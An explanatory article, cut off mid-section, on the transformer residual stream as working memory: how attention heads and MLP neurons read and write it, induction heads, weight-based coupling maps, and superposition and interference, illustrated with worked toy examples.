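# The residual stream as a transformer's working memory, and where a language model's reasoning takes place

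## What is the residual stream, and what happens in one forward pass?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models, including ChatGPT and Claude. It takes a text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token that could come next. While it runs, it keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for each token in the text. This vector is called the residual stream. Every layer of the network computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so what an early layer adds stays there for later layers unless one of them cancels it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research into the internals of neural networks, describes the stream as a shared channel through which the parts of a transformer exchange information.

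A language model can sometimes answer a two-step question without writing down the result of the first step. That result must then exist somewhere among the numbers inside the model. The residual stream is the obvious place to look, since whatever one layer passes to another goes through it.

### From tokens to scores

A forward pass is one run of the model from input to scores. An example is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, processing the prompt "the cat sat on the". OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the model's dimensions. It is an old model by now, but newer ones mostly go through the same steps.

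The tokeniser turns the prompt into five tokens from a vocabulary of 201,088. The model looks up each token in a table, the embedding matrix, and gets a vector of 2,880 numbers. These five vectors are the starting values of five residual streams, one for each position in the text. The length of each vector is the width of the stream, usually written d. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) lists 18 open models with widths from 2,880 to 8,192. Llama 70B has far fewer weights than gpt-oss-120b but a stream almost three times as wide, so a larger model does not always have a wider stream.

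The model then applies 36 layers, each with an attention part followed by an MLP part. The attention part consists of 64 attention heads working in parallel. At each position, a head computes how much weight to give to that position and each earlier one, mixes what it reads from their streams in those proportions, and adds the result to the current position's stream. At the last "the", a head might add the information that something sat. The MLP (short for multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of learned weights, applies a nonlinear function to the resulting numbers, called neurons, multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width, and adds the result to the stream. In gpt-oss-120b, every layer has 128 alternative MLPs, or "experts", and a router picks four of them for each token. If we count the attention part and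 the MLP part as one addition each per layer, every stream receives 72 additions.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by another table, the unembedding matrix. This gives one score, or logit, for each of the 201,088 tokens. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The software then picks a token, perhaps "mat", appends it to the text and runs the model again for the new position.

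### The update rule, with a small example

Write xₗ for the stream at one position after layer l, aₗ for the vector that attention adds there, and mₗ for the vector that the MLP adds. Then

xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Attention computes aₗ from the streams as they stood after layer l − 1, at this position and the earlier ones. The MLP computes mₗ from xₗ₋₁ + aₗ. Applying the rule to itself all the way down gives the unrolled form:

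xₗ = x₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₗ + mₗ)

The stream at any layer is the embedding x₀ plus the sum of everything that earlier components have added.

Suppose a model has two layers and a stream of four dimensions, and pretend that each dimension has a plain meaning. The first records that the current word is an article, the second that sitting has come up, the third that a thing to sit on should follow, and the fourth that a noun should follow. (Real streams are less tidy. A property of the text, or feature, usually corresponds to a direction that runs across many dimensions.) At the last "the" of the prompt, the additions might go like this:

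| Component | Adds | Stream afterwards | Direct share of the score for "mat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "the" | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Attention, layer 1 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| MLP, layer 1 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Attention, layer 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 2, 0, 1) | 0 |
| MLP, layer 2 | (−1, 0, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 2, 1) | 4 |

Each word in the vocabulary has its own vector in the unembedding matrix. The word's score is the dot product of that vector with the final stream, found by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the results. If "mat" has the vector (0, 0, 2, 1), its score is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. If "roof" has (0, 0, 1, 1) and "of" has (1, 0, 0, −1), they score 3 and −1. With only these three words to choose from, softmax gives "mat" about 88%, "roof" 12% and "of" 0.2%.

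The last column of the table is possible because the final step is linear. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes any token's score this way, as a sum with one term for each attention head, one for each MLP and one for the embedding. In real models, the embedding's term contributes a little to the prediction. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that the direct path from embedding to unembedding can only capture which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

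A component can be essential to an answer even if its direct share of this sum is zero, because each component's output depends on what was already in the stream. In the example, both attention rows have a direct share of zero, but the second MLP wrote "a thing to sit on" only because attention had brought in the information about sitting.

The example leaves out normalisation. Before each attention and MLP part reads the stream, the model rescales a copy of the vector to a standard size, which keeps training stable. For any one input, this means multiplying by a single number and applying some fixed operations that fold into the neighbouring weights. Researchers therefore usually drop normalisation from the equations, though this makes contributions from different layers harder to compare.

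### Up through the layers, across the text

Information travels in two directions during a forward pass. At each position, the residual stream carries it up from layer to layer. Only attention moves it sideways, from one position to another, and in a decoder-only model (the type that nearly all chatbots use) it moves only forward in the text. The stream at "sat" can receive information from the earlier word "cat", but not the other way around. In gpt-oss-120b, attention reaches back only 128 tokens in half of the layers and covers the whole text, up to 131,072 tokens, in the other half.

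The two movements can combine. In the toy example, attention in layer 2 could have read the sitting entry from the position of "on" if a head in layer 1 had already copied it there from "sat". Each hop needs its own layer, because attention in layer 2 reads the streams as layer 1 left them. Information also can't move back down within a pass, so layer 10 can't use what layer 20 computes at any position. The number of layers therefore limits how many sequential steps the model can take before it must produce a token.

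Once the software has appended "mat", the new token starts at the bottom of the stream with its own embedding. The vector at the top of the stream for "the" does not carry over. The new position can use earlier work only through attention, which looks up keys and values, the vectors that each head computed from the earlier streams at its own layer. The software stores these vectors in the KV cache so that the model doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new token.

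### Where the design and the name come from

Researchers adopted this additive structure because it made networks with many layers trainable, which was still a struggle in 2015. That year, in *Highway Networks*, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015) borrowed an idea from the LSTM, a recurrent network from the 1990s that carries a memory along a sequence and uses gates to control what enters and leaves that memory. In a highway network, the gates sit between layers. A layer's output is H(x) · T(x) + x · (1 − T(x)), where H is the layer's usual computation and the gate T takes values between 0 and 1. When T is near 0, the input passes through almost unchanged. *A Survey of Recursive and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a skip connection with a constant weight of 1 resembles the LSTM's connection from its memory to itself, except that it runs through the layers rather than through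 time.

Srivastava and colleagues trained highway networks of up to 100 layers without the drop in performance that plain networks showed at that depth. They found that most values in the trained networks stayed constant over many layers, and concluded that the gates routed information as well as aiding training. So the idea of a path that carries information past the layers is about as old as the design.

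*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) dropped the gates. Its block is F(x) + x, followed by a nonlinear function. "Residual" refers to F, which only has to learn the difference between input and output. In *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) moved the nonlinear function off the main path and wrote down the unrolled sum, five years before anyone used it in this form to interpret transformers. They also tested how much the clean path mattered in a 110-layer image classifier, which had an error rate of 6.61% with plain addition. When they halved both the carried vector and the added one in every block, the error rate rose to 12.35%, and when they halved only the carried one, training failed. This is unsurprising because the network has 54 such blocks, and 54 halvings leave less than one part in ten quadrillion of the input on the direct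 path.

The transformer inherited the additive path, and Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave it the name still used today, the "residual stream". Earlier papers often called the vector an "embedding". Elhage's group preferred the new name partly because the vector at one position often holds information about other tokens, which "embedding" does not suggest. They traced the design back to highway networks and LSTMs. They also made an early comparison between the stream and memory. Since information persists until a layer deletes it, the stream's dimensions become something like "memory" or "bandwidth".

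Some recent models modify the standard residual stream. DeepSeek (2026) gives its V4 models four parallel streams per position, each 7,168 numbers wide in the larger model. Every layer reads a weighted mix of the four and writes its output back to all of them with different weights, and a small matrix mixes the streams between layers. DeepSeek restricts that matrix so that the mixing cannot amplify the signal, because the unrestricted version often made training unstable. In another variant, attention residuals, each layer computes weights over the outputs of earlier layers and reads their weighted sum instead of their plain sum (*Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, 2026). The model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reduces the overhead of this method by grouping the older outputs into blocks. Most methods for studying the stream assume there is only one, and *Ablate and Rescue* (2026)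 warns that they do not transfer directly to models with several. Findings about ordinary transformers may need to be rechecked on these designs.

### Working memory, and the four stores of a language model

In *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*, a podcast conversation from March 2024, Patel asked the two AI researchers where in a model reasoning and storage happen. Bricken, who studied model internals at Anthropic, had no "super crisp answer". He pictured the residual stream as a river carrying a boat that picks up passengers from side streams, which represent the attention heads and MLPs. Douglas, who had worked on Gemini, compared the stream to working memory and to a computer's RAM.

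In psychology, working memory is the store that holds a few items of information for a matter of seconds while a person uses them, such as the digit to carry when adding in one's head. It differs from long-term memory, which keeps facts and skills for years. A store that only held information briefly, without the person using it to think, would be called short-term memory.

The residual stream fits some of this. It is temporary, and the layers keep reading and changing it as they compute. But it serves one position for one pass, whereas a person can hold a digit in mind across several steps of a sum. A model that needs an intermediate result some tokens later has to find it in another store. There are four to keep apart, and gpt-oss-120b gives an idea of their sizes:

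| Store | What it holds | Size | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | What the model learned in training | 116.8 billion numbers | Until someone trains the model further |
| Residual stream | The running result at one position | 2,880 numbers per position | One forward pass |
| KV cache | Keys and values from earlier positions, at every layer | Up to 36,864 numbers per token | As long as the software keeps that stretch of text in use |
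| Written text | The prompt and everything the model has written, including any reasoning | One of 201,088 tokens per position | Until a user or the software removes it |

The figure for the cache is 36 layers × 8 sets of keys and values × 64 dimensions × 2 (a key and a value). Per token, that is almost thirteen times the width of the stream, although the layers that attend only to the last 128 tokens can drop their older entries. The cache grows with the text, so it takes a lot of memory when the text is long. At a context of one million tokens, DeepSeek cut the cache of its larger V4 model to 10% of what its previous model needed.

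Written text is by far the narrowest of the four stores. Choosing one token out of 201,088 conveys less than 18 bits, however much information was in the 2,880 numbers used to choose it. Text is also the only store that people can read directly, and the easiest to edit. OpenAI tells developers to delete the model's reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation. DeepSeek's V4 models keep that reasoning while they work with tools and discard it in ordinary chat.

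### Tools for testing what the stream holds

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors to predict some property, such as whether the text has mentioned an animal. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain that information, but Barez and colleagues caution that this alone is not evidence that the model uses the information.

Ablation removes a component's output or a single direction in the stream to see what the model can no longer do. Without the second MLP, the toy model above would score "mat" and "roof" equally.

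In activation patching, researchers copy an internal vector from one run into another. They might take the vector at "on" in "the cat sat on the", use it to replace the vector at "under" in "the cat hid under the", and check whether the prediction shifts towards "mat". If it does, the copied vector carried information that affects the prediction.

Steering means adding a chosen direction to the stream while the model runs, to change its behaviour in a particular way. For example, researchers have found directions that make a model more or less likely to refuse a request. But as Barez and colleagues note, the model may also represent refusal in other ways that the experiment would not reveal.

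## How do attention heads and MLP layers read from the stream and write to it?

Attention heads and MLP neurons read the residual stream by multiplying it by learned weights, and write to it by adding a vector. Later components can use what earlier ones wrote, and some of the best-understood mechanisms in language models consist of two or three such steps.

### One attention head, step by step

An attention head reads from the stream with three weight matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, and writes to it with a fourth, W_O. The head's vectors are much shorter than the stream's. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for much of this work, the stream has 768 dimensions and each head's vectors have 64.

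Write xᵢ for the stream at position i (the subscript now marks the position, not the layer). To update position i, the head goes through these steps:

1. It computes a query from the stream at position i: qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ.
2. It computes a key from every position j up to and including i: kⱼ = W_K xⱼ.
3. It scores each position by the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length (8 in GPT-2 small).
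4. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which add up to 1.
5. It computes a value from each position, vⱼ = W_V xⱼ, and adds the values together in proportion to the weights.
6. It multiplies the sum by W_O, which brings it back to the full width, and adds the result to xᵢ.

In the two-hop example above, a head in layer 1 copied the information about sitting from "sat" to "on". To put numbers on this, take only the words "cat sat on" and a stream with five entries. The first three record whether the word is a noun, a verb or a preposition. The fourth records that sitting has come up, and the fifth that a thing to sit on should follow. Suppose that this head's queries, keys and values are single numbers. The query is 4 times the preposition entry, the key is the verb entry and the value is the sitting entry. At "on", the query is 4, and the head computes:

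| Position | Stream | Key | Score | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.018 | 0 |
| sat | (0, 1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 4 | 0.965 | 1 |
| on | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.018 | 0 |

Softmax raises e to the power of each score, which gives about 54.6, 1 and 1, and divides each result by their total, 56.6. The weighted sum of the values is 0.965. If W_O writes this number into the sitting entry, the stream at "on" becomes (0, 0, 1, 0.965, 0).

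The weights always add up to 1, so a head must always attend to something. When no position matches, trained heads often put most of their weight on a default token, such as the first one in the text, whose value vector is small. The fixed total also makes a match harder to pick out in a long text. With 1,000 other positions scoring 0, a position scoring 4 would get a weight of only about 5%.

### Where to read and what to copy

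The four matrices work in pairs. The score between positions i and j, before the division, is xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ, so where the head attends depends on W_Q and W_K only through the product W_Qᵀ W_K. What it copies from a position depends only on W_O W_V. Elhage and colleagues called these products the query-key (QK) circuit and the output-value (OV) circuit. In GPT-2 small, each is a table of 768 × 768 numbers, but it can use only 64 independent directions of the stream because the head's own vectors have only 64 entries. The software never computes these tables, since this would waste a lot of computation.

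The toy head shows that the two circuits are independent. If its value came from the noun entry instead, it would still give "sat" a weight of 0.965, but it would copy only 0.018, from "cat". If its key came from the noun entry, it would attend to "cat" and copy little from "sat".

This split can cause errors. Suppose a head attends from "in" and from "at" back to "keep", and raises the scores of "mind" and "bay" to help predict "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". What it copies depends only on "keep", so it also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in models with a single attention layer.

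The query-key circuit is harder to read from the weights in models with rotary position embeddings. These models rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position before taking the dot product, so the effective table of attention scores changes with the distance between the two tokens.

### MLP neurons

An MLP neuron reads from one direction of the stream and writes along another. If its read direction is r and its write direction is w, it adds g(r · x) w to the stream, where x is the neuron's input from the stream and g is the nonlinear function. In GPT-2 small, each layer has 3,072 neurons, and the MLP's output is the sum of their contributions.

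Suppose a neuron in the toy model has input weights (0, 0, 1, 1, 0), so it adds the preposition and sitting entries. It then subtracts 1 and sets any negative result to zero. At "on", before the head copies the sitting entry, this gives 1 − 1 = 0 and the neuron writes nothing. After the head copies it, the result is 1 + 0.965 − 1 = 0.965, which the neuron writes into the fifth entry, "a thing to sit on should follow". The neuron responds only when both entries are present at the same position, which a purely linear component couldn't do.

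*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) describes both attention heads and MLPs as selecting from a set of values. A head selects among positions in the text, and it computes each position's key and value from the residual stream there. An MLP selects among its neurons, whose read directions act as keys and whose write directions act as values. Training fixes these directions, so an MLP looks things up in what the model learned, while a head looks things up in the current text. Softmax also gives a head a fixed total of weight to divide among positions, whereas any number of neurons can be active at once.

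MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights, but most of what follows is about attention heads because researchers understand them better. With the attention weights held fixed, a head's output is a linear function of the streams it reads, so researchers can calculate its effect by multiplying matrices. They can't do this for an MLP layer because it contains a nonlinear function.

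### How one component uses another's output

The toy neuron depends on the toy head because it reads the entry the head writes to. The dot product of the neuron's read direction, (0, 0, 1, 1, 0), and the head's write direction, (0, 0, 0, 1, 0), is 1. If the head had written to the noun entry instead, the dot product would be 0 and the neuron would have received nothing from the head. For whole layers, the same calculation is the matrix product W_I W_O, where W_O holds the earlier layer's output weights and W_I the later layer's input weights. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. They act like a direct connection between two layers, however far apart, because the stream carries the earlier layer's output forward unless something in between cancels it.

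Only these products matter for the model's behaviour. Rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, would change all the entries but leave the predictions the same. This is one reason researchers look for features in directions and don't expect a single entry to mean anything.

A head has three inputs from the stream, so it can use an earlier head's output in three ways:

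| Route | Where the earlier head wrote | What changes in the later head | Product of the two heads' circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | At the position that the later head is updating | What it matches against | QKᵀ (later) × OV (earlier) |
| Keys | At a position that it may attend to | How well that position matches | QK (later) × OV (earlier) |
| Values | At a position that it attends to | What it copies from there | OV (later) × OV (earlier) |

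Researchers call these Q-, K- and V-composition. Two heads linked by V-composition act like an additional head. For example, if two heads in successive layers each copy from the previous token, together they move information by two tokens. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend one token back but none that attend two back, and suggested that V-composition might be the reason.

GPT-2 small combines several of these routes to complete sentences like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier researchers traced the heads involved by patching individual connections. Duplicate-token heads mark that "John" has appeared before. Inhibition heads read this information through their values and pass it on. Mover heads, which copy a name to the output, use it in their queries, so they attend less to "John".

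In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that these connections can be very narrow. They split each head's output-value circuit into 64 pieces, each of which reads from one direction and writes to another. A single piece of an inhibition head usually accounted for most of its coupling to the mover head, and deleting it generally cut the mover head's preference for the right name by 7–14%. By scaling that piece up or down, they could switch the mover head's attention between the first and second names, whatever they were. The link from duplicate-token heads to inhibition heads used two dimensions. They found no such narrow channel between previous-token heads and induction heads, which connect through keys. One likely explanation is that an inhibition head only has to convey which of two names to avoid, whereas a previous-token head has to convey which of about 50,000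 tokens it read.

### The induction head

An induction head continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. If "cat" was followed by "table" earlier on, the head raises the score of "table" when "cat" comes up again. This takes two hops, and so two attention layers. Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, use the words light, cat, table and water as an example. Suppose the text is "light cat table water light cat":

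| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds there | Does it match "cat"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | light | Nothing useful | No |
| 2 | cat | "The token before was light" | No |
| 3 | table | "The token before was cat" | Yes |
| 4 | water | "The token before was table" | No |
| 5 | light | "The token before was water" | No |
| 6 | cat | "The token before was light" | No |

In the first step, a previous-token head in an early layer attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity into the current position's stream, along directions that don't overwrite the current token's identity. In the second step, a head in a later layer computes its query at position 6 from the current token, "cat", and its keys from the directions the previous-token head wrote to. Position 3 matches best because the token before it is also "cat". The head's value there comes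 from the token at that position, "table", so its output raises the score of "table" as the next word.

The shift by one position is essential because the head would attend to the earlier "cat" and copy "cat" if the keys came from each position's own token.

Elhage and colleagues worked this out in a two-layer model without MLPs. They tested it on random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of ordinary language is no help, and the heads still attended to the right places. A software bug affected their original diagram of which heads feed which. The corrected diagram still links the previous-token head to the induction heads, but it also shows two of the induction heads using a head that attends to several recent tokens, so the mechanism is a little more complicated than the two steps above.

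The same behaviour appears in GPT-2 small. When Ji-An and colleagues gave the model a random sequence twice, head L5H1 (layer 5, head 1, counting from zero) attended mostly to the start-of-text token during the first pass. During the repeat, it attended mostly to the token that had followed the current token in the first pass.

A model can also build an induction head through queries. At the second "cat", a duplicate-token head finds the first "cat" and writes its position, 2, into the stream. A later head uses that position in its query to find position 3 and copies "table" from there. This version needs position information in the stream, which GPT-2 adds at the start. Rotary models don't add it to the stream, so they can't build the head in the same way.

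### A map of every possible connection

Researchers found the induction head by starting from a behaviour and working back to a few heads. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, went the other way and scored every possible connection in a model from its weights, without choosing a behaviour first. If W is the matrix with which one component writes and R the matrix with which a later one reads, the coupling coefficient is

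C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C runs from 0, when the reader picks up nothing that the writer can write, to 1, when both use the same single direction. For two neurons, it is the cosine of the angle between the write direction of one and the read direction of the other, ignoring the sign. For the toy head and neuron above, it is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

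Randomly rotating either side's directions gives an average C² of exactly 1/d, where d is the width of the stream. The chance level in the toy model is therefore 0.2, while the head and neuron score 0.5. In GPT-2 small, chance is 1/768, or a C of about 0.036.

Wang mapped seven models: GPT-2 small, medium and large, GPT-Neo-125M, and Pythia-160m, 2.8B and 6.9B. The largest has about 134 billion candidate connections, mostly between neurons, and mapping it took 11 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Averaged over the three routes, the share of head pairs at least two standard deviations from chance ranged from 70% to 89% across the models.

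This figure includes pairs that are coupled more weakly than chance. In GPT-2 small, 55% of pairs were above chance for keys and 34% below, but for values only 25% were above and 65% below. Many heads therefore write to parts of the stream that later heads hardly read. Wang describes why so many value pairs fall below chance as an open question. Training creates both patterns, since only 2–3% of pairs in a randomly initialised model are that far from chance in either direction. In Pythia-160m, strong coupling appeared within the first 1,000 training steps, and most of the below-chance coupling developed later.

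Trained networks easily differ from chance, so to map the connections between GPT-2 small's heads, Wang compared each pair with others of the same type and the same distance in layers, and kept 1,051 of 28,512 candidate connections. A clustering algorithm then sorted the connected heads into five communities. This analysis recovered the wiring of the induction circuit from the weights alone. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's main induction heads, and the previous-token head L4H11 had the strongest coupling to each induction head's keys.

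Wang then tested what this community does, using prompts that contained 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. Wang measured copying by how much better the model predicted the second half than the first. To ablate a head, Wang replaced its mixed value vector with that vector's average, so the head still wrote to the stream but its output no longer depended on the text.

| Heads ablated in GPT-2 small | Number | Copying lost |
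|---|---|---|
| The five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% |
| Previous-token head L4H11 | 1 | 1.9% |
| The other heads in the community | 24 | 13.5% |
| L4H11 and the other heads together | 25 | 72.9% |
| The whole community | 30 | 94.7% |

Removing a random set of 30 heads from the same layers typically causes a drop of only 1.9%, so the community is clearly important for copying. L4H11, the map's top writer into the induction heads, is almost dispensable on its own. It matters a great deal once the other 24 heads are also removed, so some of them can evidently compensate for its loss. A strong coupling therefore doesn't mean that the model depends on that particular connection.

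The result is harder to interpret in some of the other models. In Pythia-2.8B, ablating the community removed 97.1% of copying, but the community contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads. Ablating an equally large random set of heads from outside it removed only 2.9%, so size alone doesn't explain the effect. Still, a group that large doesn't much narrow down which heads do the copying. In GPT-Neo, even ablating random sets of heads removed most of the copying, and Wang doesn't count that model as evidence.

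### Two directions that induction depends on

Wang also used the couplings to look for directions of the stream that matter for induction. Wang found the ten directions that heads and embedding tables use most strongly overall, then picked the two with the highest ratio of positional information to token information. Deleting these two from the stream at the input of every layer and before the final scores removed 82–96% of the copying in six models, while deleting two random directions removed at most 3%. In Pythia-6.9B, two directions are 0.05% of the stream's width.

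GPT-2 plausibly needs position information for this, because its previous-token heads have to find the position before the current one. But the deletion also harmed ordinary prediction. The loss on natural text rose by 1.3–3.4 nats in the three GPT-2 models and by 8.1–9.7 nats in the three Pythia models. A rise of 1.3 nats reduces the geometric mean probability of the correct next token to about 27% of what it was, and a rise of 9.7 nats reduces it by a factor of more than 16,000. Because the deletion damaged far more than induction in Pythia, the evidence for a special induction subspace is weak there, though it is reasonable in GPT-2.

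In GPT-2 medium and large, deleting the two directions along which the stream varies most removed slightly more copying than deleting Wang's pair did, but also damaged ordinary prediction more. The Pythia models use rotary embeddings and have no table of positions, so Wang couldn't rely on the weights alone and had to run the models on random tokens to estimate which directions carry position.

### What a map made from weights cannot show

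The map shows which connections the weights allow, and Wang states that it does not measure which of them a model uses on a given text. A later head may be able to read an earlier head's output but never attend to the position where that output is, or the earlier head may write almost nothing on most inputs.

Researchers also disagree about how to score a connection. Merullo and colleagues found the whole-head version of the coupling coefficient too noisy in GPT-2 small, where heads known to work together didn't reliably score higher than random ones. Splitting heads into pieces made the known links easier to distinguish. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, object that the coefficient gives extra weight to the directions that a matrix amplifies most. Their alternative measures only how much the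 directions available to two heads overlap, regardless of amplification. If two heads share 10 of their 64 directions and the rest are perpendicular, the score is 10.

Across all head pairs in GPT-2 small, the two measures mostly agree, with rank correlations of 0.84–0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% of either measure, the correlations drop to between −0.25 and 0.19. This matters because maps of the connections between heads show the top pairs. Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that their top 20 contains more heads with known roles. This is only modest evidence, since a head without a known role may be one that nobody has studied. Wang keeps the amplification on purpose, because a direction that a head barely amplifies has little effect on what the head does. Both methods find the link from L4H11 to the induction heads.

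Finding out which connections a model uses requires running it. Chen and colleagues record a single forward pass and hold its attention weights and neuron activations fixed. Each score inside the model then splits into a sum of contributions from earlier components, which lets them trace a prediction back through queries, keys and values. On 100 sentences of the "John and Mary" type, they traced the keys of GPT-2 small's induction heads and found previous-token heads among the sources 98% of the time. In Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, their scores also predicted fairly well which components the model would be most damaged by cutting off from later ones, with rank correlations of 0.72–0.96 within layers.

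Even a contribution during an actual run does not prove that a component matters for the task. Components in the first layer received a lot of credit on every prompt, including prompts from which Chen and colleagues had removed the task, so the contribution of these components works more like a constant. The heads that earlier patching experiments had identified lost much of their credit on the prompts without the task.

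Both kinds of map usually treat each head as one unit, which may be the wrong way to divide up the model. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) broke the weights of a small four-layer model into simple pieces without assuming that a mechanism stays inside one head. They trained the pieces so that only a few are necessary on any input and removing even the most harmful combination of the others has little effect. The pieces in the attention layers typically spanned several heads, including those that attend to the previous token. In that model, a map of heads would show one previous-token mechanism as several separate connections.

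## How much can the stream hold, and how is it cleared?

A later component can use what an earlier one wrote only if it can distinguish that from everything else in the stream. The stream must be crowded, as Elhage and colleagues calculated, because an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, 25 MLP layers have written to the stream, and together they have 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions. The MLP layers in the second half, which read from the stream, have another 100 times as many.

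Attention heads also write to the stream. In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads can write along 64 directions, for a total of 768, the full width of the stream. After six layers, heads and neurons together have 30 directions to write along for each dimension of the stream.

The number of neurons overstates how many different things the layers write to the stream, since an inactive neuron writes nothing and several neurons may write much the same thing. Elhage and colleagues also found that the embedding and unembedding tables of wide models mostly use a small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest for the layers in between. Even so, the layers probably have far more to write than the stream has separate dimensions to hold.

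### More features than dimensions

A stream of width d has room for at most d directions that are all perpendicular to each other. If each feature had its own perpendicular direction, a component could read any feature without picking up the others, but the model could represent only d features. In superposition, the model stores more features than the stream has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular. As a result, a component that reads one feature also picks up a little of the others.

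Take three features, A, B and C, in a stream with only two dimensions. Their directions are 120° apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A neuron reads a feature by taking the dot product of the feature's direction with the stream and setting negative results to zero.

| Features present | Stream | Readings for A, B, C | After setting negatives to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
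| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that is active alone comes through perfectly. When two are active, each comes through at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out completely. Superposition therefore suits features that seldom occur together. This is probably true of most features of text, since few sentences are about, for example, both tax law and knitting.

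Wide streams do much better than this, because random directions in them are almost perpendicular. If we rotate the coordinate system so that one of two random vectors of length 1 lies along an axis, their cosine is the other vector's entry on that axis. The squares of that vector's d entries add up to 1, so each square is 1/d on average and a typical entry is about 1/√d in size. At a width of 4,096, this is 1/64, or about 0.016.

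Much larger cosines are very rare. The chance that the cosine of two random directions exceeds ε in absolute value is at most 2e^(−dε²/2), so one can draw about e^(dε²/4) random directions and still expect fewer than one pair with a cosine above ε. At a width of 4,096, this gives about 28,000 directions for a limit of 0.1 and about 6 × 10¹⁷ for a limit of 0.2. Doubling the width squares these numbers, so a stream of 8,192 dimensions has room for about 780 million directions at the 0.1 limit, and a large model is unlikely to run out.

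### Interference

The tighter limit is on how many features can be present at the same time. Suppose k features are present, each with strength 1, and a component reads a feature that is absent. The reading should be 0, but each of the k features adds its cosine with the read direction, which is typically about 1/√d in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. These contributions partly cancel, so their sum grows with √k rather than k. The typical noise is therefore √k × 1/√d, or √(k/d).

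The table shows what this means at a width of 4,096, assuming the noise follows a bell curve and a component treats the feature as present when the reading is above 0.5.

| Features present (k) | Typical noise | Chance that an absent feature reads above 0.5 | False readings per 100,000 absent features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.0003% | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.07% | 69 |
| 400 | 0.31 | 5.5% | 5,500 |

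When 50 of 100,000 possible features are present, the model can identify them almost perfectly, but when 400 are present, false readings far outnumber true ones. The noise depends only on the ratio k/d, the number of features present divided by the stream's width, so a stream twice as wide can carry twice as many features at the same noise level. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, 50 features already produce a noise of 0.26.

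The formula doesn't give the number of features a real stream carries, though researchers have measured the capacity of one small part of the stream, the J-space, which relates to words the model may say now or later. The formula also covers only features at a single position. Confusion between items stored at different positions, as in a memory test called the N-back task, also involves attention.

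Real features are not random. Training can assign directions that interfere less to features that often occur together, and overlapping directions to features that never do. This would fit Wang's finding that most head pairs in GPT-2 small are coupled through their values more weakly than expected by chance.

Related features may share part of their direction. If "cat" and "dog" overlap in this way, a component that reads "cat" will respond a little whenever the text mentions a dog. These errors don't average out as random ones do, but they can still be useful because many continuations suit both animals.

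Features also differ in strength. With strengths s₁, s₂, …, sₖ, the noise is √((s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²)/d), so one feature of strength 20 adds as much noise to other readings as 400 features of strength 1. If the features are nearly perpendicular, the sum of squares is about the squared length of the stream vector. The noise is therefore roughly that length divided by √d, and anything that lengthens the vector makes a feature of fixed strength harder to read.

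Neurons can discard weak noise by subtracting a threshold, as the toy neuron above did when it subtracted 1. An attention head applies no such threshold when it copies a value, so it copies the noise along with the signal.

### Erasing what an earlier layer wrote

A component's output stays in the residual stream until another component cancels it. In the "cat sat on the" example, the second MLP did this by adding −1 to the entry for articles.

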